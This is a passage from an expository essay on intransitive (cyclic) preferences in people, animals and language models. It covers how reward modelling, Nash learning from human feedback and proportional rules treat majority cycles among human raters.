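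In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students and tailored the applicants to each student's earlier answers. About 31% of the triples were circular, compared with the 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive frequencies.

Tversky pointed out that screening doesn't matter if the question is whether a given student's choices are circular. But because of the screening, five out of eight is not a rate for students in general. If the ten students he sent home had no cycles, the rate was five in 18. The rate would also have changed with the gambles. Of another 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the gambles above, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

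### One person with several orderings

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that even a clear failure of the weak form doesn't show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Their example is a professor who lets her student name two places on campus and always picks the closer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and ranks the places by distance:

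- Monday: alumni center, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni center
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni center, library

The three colleagues who disagreed about sugar had these same rankings, but here one person switches among them from day to day. Over many weeks, her choices form the same cycle by the same two-to-one margins, even though her preferences are transitive each time she chooses.

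Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed another test. Suppose a person always has some transitive ordering, which may change from one choice to the next. If she prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both must be true at least 80% of the time. Whenever both are true, she also prefers A to C, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

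Choices can satisfy this condition, called the triangle inequality, and break the weak form, or the reverse. The professor breaks the weak form but satisfies the inequality, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone with frequencies of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies the weak form but breaks the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to Tversky's eight students, six had frequencies outside the permitted range, but only one was outside it by more than chance could explain. Other researchers had found in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of the weak form was significant when tested with the correct statistics.

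Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set of gambles with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. That is fewer than expected by chance at the usual 5% level. They concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences in people.

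### Why repeating the choice helps

Birnbaum objects that both tests can reject transitive preferences and pass intransitive ones. Suppose someone always has the ranking X ≻ Y ≻ Z but makes mistakes on 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. She then chooses the option she prefers 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, which violates the triangle inequality even though she has a single, transitive ranking.

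Suppose someone's preferences form the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X ≻ Y ≻ Z the rest of the time. She chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. These choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality and even strong stochastic transitivity, though her preferences are cyclic most of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude mixtures of intransitive preferences.

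The frequencies for each pair don't contain enough information to settle this, so Birnbaum looks at whole patterns of answers. In his "true and error" model, each person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session, so any change of answer comes from a mistake. If someone makes mistakes on a fraction e of her choices, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An 18% rate of changed answers therefore implies a 10% error rate.

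Real cycles repeat more often than cycles caused by errors. If 10% of choices are errors, the woman with the steady ranking shows the same cycle twice in a row with probability 0.081², or about 0.7%, while someone who really has that cycle shows it twice with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

### Lotteries modelled on the dice

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for better lotteries to test. They started from sets of numbers that beat one another in a circle, like the three dice, and adjusted the prizes. In their most successful set, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

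- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 whatever happens
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

In a set of three gambles, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z more than X with probability 5/9. Researchers gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 such sets. Each student chose from every pair twice and received real money for one choice. One set was a control that the researchers didn't expect to produce many cycles.

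In the control, 6% of the triples of choices were circular, compared with 26.5% outside it. For the set above, the figure was almost 60%. Noise alone can't easily explain so many. Someone who randomly drew one of the professor's three orderings for each choice would produce a circle a third of the time, and no other mixture of transitive orderings would produce circles more often. Someone who followed one ordering but chose at random between one pair of options could produce a circle half the time.

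The 26 students who showed the same cycle in both rounds are even stronger evidence, but their cycle ran in the opposite direction to the one produced by always picking the likelier winner. A person following that rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and nobody did so in both rounds. The 26 chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, as regret theory predicts. The dice helped Butler and Pogrebna find lotteries that lead people to choose in cycles, but the rule of picking the likelier winner, which motivated the design, doesn't explain those cycles.

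They also asked the students to rank all three lotteries. The students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time, though they had chosen it over Z only 35.5% of the time when those were the only two options. No mixture of fixed orderings can produce this, because anyone who ranks Y first also prefers it to Z. However, X may have changed how the students thought about Y and Z. If so, their preferences depended on which options were available, which is different from having a stable cycle.

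Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51% of the students had a real cycle over the lotteries above, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. His model fits the answers to this set badly, so the estimate is less certain than that margin implies. Across all the sets, the average estimate for cycles in the same direction was 18%. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings.

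Group results like these don't show whether a few people always have cycles or many people sometimes do. To find out, Birnbaum gave lotteries of this type to 22 people over 30 sessions in a 2021 experiment, and asked them to make each choice 60 times. Seven had significant cycles at least some of the time. Fourteen changed their true preferences at some point, which supports Regenwetter and colleagues' suspicion that people don't keep one ordering. But it also undermines their statistics, which treat every answer as an independent draw from the same distribution.

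The two experiments found very different rates, one person in 18 and seven in 22, but they used different lotteries as well as different tests. Butler and Pogrebna's control shows how much the lotteries matter. The same students produced cycles 60% of the time with one set of lotteries and 6% of the time with another. An estimate of how often people are intransitive therefore means little without a description of the options they were choosing from.

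### Evidence from response times

Economists have also tried to separate cycles from noise by timing people's choices. We usually decide quickly when we have a clear preference and slowly when we are torn, so response times add information to the choices themselves. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use these times to work out which option someone prefers even when her choices vary, without assuming that her preferences are transitive. They conclude that some patterns of choice cannot come from any model that combines transitive preferences with noise.

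This contradicts Regenwetter and colleagues' view that the evidence for cycles is weak. Unlike Birnbaum's method, it doesn't require an estimate of the error rate for each question. It does assume that speed is a good guide to strength of preference, but a person may also be slow because a lottery is complicated.

### Animals that choose in circles

Some evidence for intransitive choice comes from animals. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed a study of 12 birds and found significant violations of transitivity in four, a much higher proportion than among their students. Biologists have suggested that such choices can benefit an animal. In a model by John McNamara and colleagues, an animal that gets food as fast as possible can choose intransitively, because its current options indicate what will be available soon. It may do best to eat a small item first if the larger one will still be there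 afterwards, but not if the larger one is about to disappear. The animal has one consistent goal, food, so its choices seem inconsistent only if we describe each option by the item taken. The same was true of the guest who wouldn't take the largest slice of cake.

### Cycles in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, but they still have to tell real cycles from noise in its answers, as they do with people. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, gave each outcome a single utility and treated variation in a model's answers as noise around it. The paper reported that larger models had more coherent preferences and fewer cycles.

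Xu and colleagues (2025) found cycles in a more practical setting, where one language model judges the answers of others. Developers often save time by having the judge compare every system with a single baseline. Suppose the judge favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If A is the baseline, C wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%, so C ranks above B, even though the judge favours B when it compares B and C directly. The ranking depends on which system the developers chose as the baseline.

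Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether noise could account for such results. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from a project called the Moral Machine
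- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

They gave every model each pair in four wordings and in both orders, with random labels, because such small changes can affect a model's answers. Some of the answers really are circular. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, chooses to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

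To test for this, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often a model picked them. For every three items, they measured how far the model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time falls short by 20 percentage points, because it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. They then simulated how large the average shortfall would be if every item had a single score and the same kind of noise affected them all. The real shortfall was almost always too large for this explanation. When they looked at one wording and one order at a time, they could reject the single-score explanation for every model on every task.

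### What breaking the strong form proves

They conclude that no single ordering can explain the models' answers, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The woman choosing between Rome and Paris would fail it, although her choices contain no cycle. So would Birnbaum's person, who always has the same ranking but falls short by 20 points because she makes more mistakes on one pair than on the others.

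The test therefore rules out a single ordering with equal and independent noise on every item, which researchers commonly assume when they fit one score per item. But it doesn't show how often the models have cycles, or that they have more than one ordering.

### Fitting a mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is that a language model contains several transitive orderings, perhaps because it learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings. In their statistical model, each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, chosen at random with fixed weights. Answers from each ordering follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except for some that are coin tosses.

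They report an effective number of orderings, which takes the weights into account. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
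| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly.

Eight of the 28 entries are 1.00, which means that one ordering fits best. Yet the earlier test rejected a single ordering with equal noise in these cases too. Since the mixture model found only one ordering, something else must have violated the strong form, and unequal error rates are an obvious candidate. If so, they may also explain some of the apparent orderings in the other 20 cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

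The highest numbers are also doubtful. Two entries are close to five, the most the model allowed, and in simulations the model recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Prediction is a better test, because extra orderings that only describe noise shouldn't help predict new data. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as the Bradley–Terry model. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. This supports the mixture for some models and tasks, but it isn't independent evidence that the orderings exist inside a model. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for that evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

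All seven models have at most 35 billion parameters, so they are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. If cycles become rarer with scale, as *Utility Engineering* reported, these results may not hold for larger systems.

### Mistakes and preferences

On the factual tasks, a circle is a factual error rather than a cycle of preferences. Cities have definite populations, so a model that puts Denver above Chicago, Chicago above Houston and Houston above Denver has made at least one mistake. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering puts it 41st out of the 50 cities in the test, and two other orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Almost 14% of the triples that include Denver break the strong form, compared with 6% overall.

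Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and contrast it with the moral dilemmas, where they think the orderings represent different systems of value. In the human answers, for instance, they found one ordering with a weight of 59% that protects children and pregnant women, and another with 26% that protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only an ordering like the first.

The human answers came from many people, who could plausibly disagree in this way. The interpretation is less secure for a single language model. Confusion about Denver and a conflict of values look the same in the statistics, so a high number of orderings on the moral task could come from either. Gemma 3 12B has about two orderings on that task, but Chawla and colleagues couldn't match either ordering to a recognisable moral outlook.

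A single ordering isn't always a sign of understanding. Someone who ranked isotopes alphabetically would be perfectly transitive without knowing anything about their half-lives. Three models have only one ordering for half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suspect that models with no useful knowledge of the subject settle on one uninformative ranking.

### What changing one's mind can cost

These experiments make it harder to defend Davidson's view that an apparent cycle shows only that the observer has misread the person, though they can't refute the norm of transitivity. We could still explain the 26 Warwick students' answers as mistakes or changes of mind, but it would be odd for so many people to make the same mistakes twice.

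Most of Tversky's students were sure that their preferences were transitive. When one saw his own circular choices, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere, which suggests he accepted the norm that preferences should be transitive. But when Tversky explained the shortcut behind such choices, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. He apparently approved of both the norm and a rule that breaks it, so his approval can't settle which is right.

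The difference between a real cycle and a mixture of orderings matters a great deal for the norm of transitivity but less for someone trying to exploit the agent. Suppose a language model draws one of the professor's three orderings at random for each question, and would pay a cent to swap what it holds for anything it currently prefers. It holds A, and someone offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, at a cent each. It accepts each offer with probability 2/3, so it accepts all three with probability 8/27, or about 30%. If it does, it ends up with A again and has lost three cents, much as Mr. S. lost money in the standard pump, although none of its orderings is cyclic.

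Gustafsson's argument applies to cyclic preferences that someone has all at once, so it doesn't show that this model is irrational. If the model is irrational, that is because of how often its ordering changes and why. The professor has a good reason to change her ordering, since she teaches in a different building each day, but a model has no good reason to rank Denver third in one answer and 41st in the next.

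## How should models trained on human comparisons treat cycles?

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. When people disagree, their combined choices can form a majority cycle, as the three colleagues' votes on sugar did. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and that the people who compare them, the raters, fall into three groups:

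| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. How a model should treat this prompt depends on how we interpret the cycle. It could be a mistake, a real disagreement between people, or a sign that the prompt leaves out something the raters cared about.

### What one score per answer returns

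The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model on the comparisons, usually by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, so that it gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that, of any two answers, the one a majority prefers gets the higher score. Assuming no ties, they prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. Without a cycle, some answer beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat. They also prove that every longer cycle contains three answers that form a cycle, so checking triples is enough.

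A reward model trained on cyclic comparisons still gives each answer a score. If it has enough data and can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers by their average win rate against the answers in the comparison set, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. In our example, the average win rates are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, and the fitted scores are about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20. With these scores, the model predicts that 52% of raters prefer B to A, but only 35% do.

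Training can turn small gaps like these into large ones. With the usual penalty, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely, the model gives B 38% of the time when β is 1 and about 97% when β is 50.

B is a defensible compromise, since fewer raters rank it last than A or C. But it comes first only because of which answers the developers compared. Suppose the set also contains reworded copies of an answer, and that raters choose between copies by tossing a coin:

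| Comparison set | Average win rate of A | Of B | Of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version of each | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% | B |
| Two versions of B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% | A |
| Four versions of A | 51% | 43% | 53% | C |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the problem is likely to arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

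Another common step is to replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. In our example, each answer then wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same score.

### Whether cycles are almost certain

Liu and colleagues also studied how often majority cycles would arise. Three answers can be ranked in six ways. When they randomly drew the share of raters holding each ranking, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

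For larger sets of answers, they assumed that each rater draws a ranking from the Luce model. In this model, every answer has a weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With at least three raters and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

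But the cycles in this model come from the small number of raters. The chance that a rater ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. One score per answer therefore describes the whole population correctly. Suppose one answer has twice the weight of another, so that each rater prefers it with probability 2/3. A majority of three raters will prefer the worse answer 26% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. With thousands of answers, majorities of three will rank many pairs the wrong way by chance, and some of these errors will create cycles.

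The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust the majorities of small panels, but a weak reason to give up scores. The cycle in our example comes instead from groups with different rankings, and would remain however many raters we added. The Luce model has no such groups, and we can't learn from the theorem how often they produce cycles among the people who actually rate language models.

### Two models playing for preference

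Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, in 2023. Its preference model takes a pair of answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first to the second. Two language models then play a game in which both answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer.

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y, and call π its policy. The chance that people prefer an answer from π to an answer from a rival policy π′ is

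P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y ≻ y′),

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For a single prompt, the solution is a maximal lottery over the answers. The margins in our example are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, so the lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Like Mr. S.'s lottery over the three jobs, it breaks even against each option. A model that always gave the same answer would lose to some rival at least 60% of the time. B, which the reward model scores highest, gets the smallest share of the lottery because A beats it by a wide margin and C rarely beats it.

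Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities, since two versions of B would share B's 20%. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change the lottery, however slight the difference.

Some cycles lead to a single answer rather than a mixture. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats each of the others by a majority. If 51% of raters preferred a fourth answer, D, to each of A, B and C, the model would always give D.

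Developers can't list every possible answer, so in practice they approach the equilibrium through self-play. The model samples answers, estimates how often each would beat its other samples, and makes the winners more likely. These win rates change as the model changes. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B does best at first, but once B is common, A does better because it beats B, and then C does better because it beats A. The model can keep cycling this way. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the theory guarantees only that the average of all successive policies approaches the equilibrium, not that the last one does.

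Another argument for Nash learning applies with or without cycles. Suppose each rater gives every answer a private value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, where η sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. Comparisons don't fully reveal these values, so any rule may miss the answer with the highest average value. Halpern and colleagues report that for large η, the best possible average value is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning delivers, and that no rule working from such comparisons can guarantee a smaller ratio. If a method instead learns one score per answer, without a penalty, its worst-case ratio is at least about η. This favours Nash learning for a developer worried about the worst case, but it doesn't show which method does better on typical prompts.

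### Adding a cyclic part to the reward

A preference model that processes every pair of answers together is slow, because a hundred answers make 4,950 pairs. General preference models avoid this by computing a list of numbers once for each answer and calculating the comparisons from the lists. In the simplest version, each answer is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the log-odds that one answer beats another are the sine of the angle from its arrow to the other's. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time.

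This version leaves no room for an answer that beats all three. An arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle on one side of it, and three evenly spaced arrows can't all fit in a half-circle. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats everything in it. They therefore add an ordinary score r to each answer's list of numbers v:

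log-odds of y beating y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

Here W is a fixed table of numbers that makes the last term change sign when the answers swap places, much like the extra terms in the blade-chest model. In the example with arrows, a fourth answer beats the other three if its score is more than 1 higher than each of theirs, because a sine is never larger than 1.

The formula resembles the Hodge decomposition, but it separates ranking from cycles only if the lists of numbers average to zero across the answers, which Huang and colleagues assume. If three arrows lay within a half-circle, the last term alone would rank them without any cycle. So a large last term in a trained model does not by itself show that people's preferences are cyclic.

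On synthetic data that combined rankings with cycles, the hybrid model learned faster and more accurately than a general preference model. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, Huang and colleagues report a gain of 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it, and emphasise the results on ties. But a model that gives each answer a single score can represent a tie by giving two answers the same score, so the results on ties are weak evidence that real preferences contain cycles.

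They also trained language models with the hybrid, starting with its ranking part and adding the cyclic part later. The best of these models did much better than models trained by an older self-play method with either of the simpler preference models. Since that comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, we can't tell how much the cyclic part contributed.

### A Nash method that never saw a cycle

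Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) is a self-play method with a proof that the average of its policies approaches the Nash equilibrium. It also has a simpler practical version. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that version from its published description and ran it on two small open-weight models.

In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote five answers to every prompt. GPT-4o, the teacher, rated these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. Each answer rated at least 5 was paired with any answer rated at least two points lower. A one-point gap was enough if the model's own answer had beaten the teacher's. Training then made the higher-rated answer in each pair more likely.

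The main test measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, adjusting for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, while an ordinary method that learned from a fixed set of comparisons reached 37.0%. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains don't show that handling cycles helps. GPT-4o gave the answers to each prompt numerical ratings only once, and every training pair favored the higher-rated answer, so the pairs for a prompt could never form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the method handles intransitive preferences. They also evaluated individual versions of the model, whereas the guarantee applies to the average of all versions.

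The gains may have several other sources. When Tsai and colleagues left out the teacher's own answers in a separate set of runs, the win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent, so the model may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

Work on image generators makes a similar simplification. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive a Nash method whose ideal target is each image's win rate against the model's own samples. Estimating that rate exactly is impractical, so they train on pairs of preferred and rejected images with the same kind of logistic loss that the Bradley–Terry model uses. They report better images than with earlier methods, but as with the language models, something other than the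 treatment of cycles could explain the better average result. A direct test would compare a method that uses pairwise preferences with one that uses scores, on prompts where majorities are known to cycle.

### Treating the cycle as error

If the cycle is a mistake, one score per answer is the right approach. Which of three calculations is correct is a matter of fact, and averaging over many comparisons helps cancel out raters' errors. A model that gave the wrong calculation in proportion to how many raters chose it would help nobody. Developers should still make sure that near-copies of an answer don't decide the ranking.

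The three groups in our example are harder to treat this way, because each rater is consistent and more data would only confirm the cycle.

### Treating it as disagreement

Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group. No group's preferences are cyclic, so a single score per answer is enough to represent them. The system can then show several answers, let users choose whose preferences to follow, or pick a reward model at random for each reply.

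Finding the groups is difficult. Some methods sort raters by demographic traits or past choices. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that needs no predefined groups and searches for a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. But if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one split into two opposed camps. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions. Developers could also fit a separate reward model to each user, though this may reinforce the views people already have.

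Proportional rules keep a single model for everyone but give each group some influence over it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 50.1% of raters prefer one of two answers, both the standard method and Nash learning will always give that answer, unless a penalty prevents it. They want the model to give each answer with a probability of at least some fraction of the share of raters who like it best. The purest rule of this type, random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer.

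Nobody can always work out these shares from pairwise votes. Suppose half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every vote is a tie, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every vote is still a tie, but now B is the favourite of half the raters. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the votes and base the model's policy on those. In our cycle, only one set of shares is compatible, so the methods would give these results:

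| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, very weak penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Exact proportionality | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Proportionality also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But the rule depends only on first choices. If 5% of raters have a favourite answer that everyone else finds dangerous, exact proportionality still requires the model to give it 5% of the time. The rule can also pass over an answer that beats every other by a majority, so Kim and colleagues include a setting for balancing proportionality against choosing such an answer.

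Nash learning randomises for a different reason, to avoid losing to any rival, so its probabilities aren't shares of opinion. An answer's probability can even fall when raters move it up their rankings. Suppose 30% of raters hold each of the three rankings in our example and the other 10% rank the answers B, A, C. The lottery picks A half the time. If that 10% switch to A, B, C, A's probability falls to 40%. A now beats B by a larger margin, so the lottery has to pick C more often to offset A, because C beats A. This makes the lottery hard to defend as a fair way to represent people, though it is still a good way to avoid losing.

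Any random method also gives different answers to people who ask the same question. That may be welcome for poems or dinner suggestions, but it is a poor way to choose a dose of medicine.

### Treating it as missing context

Perhaps the three groups disagree because they imagined different people asking. Suppose the prompt is a question about how to fix an error in a program. Some raters may have pictured a beginner, some a professional in a hurry, and some a student who wants to understand the cause. Each answer could be best for somebody, so the model should find out who is asking before choosing. A compromise or a lottery would skip that step, and a lottery would often give the beginner the professional's answer.

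This explanation, like the finer description of Maurice's day at home, risks explaining away any cycle. But here developers can test it by adding the context to the prompt and seeing whether most new raters agree. If raters who know that a beginner is asking still split into the same three groups, the cycle reflects a disagreement about what makes a good answer.

Developers can separate disagreement from error by asking each rater the same questions more than once, as Birnbaum did with lotteries. If a rater keeps giving a consistent ranking that others reject, the rater disagrees with them. Developers can't separate the two using a dataset with only one comparison per rater, whichever training method they use.
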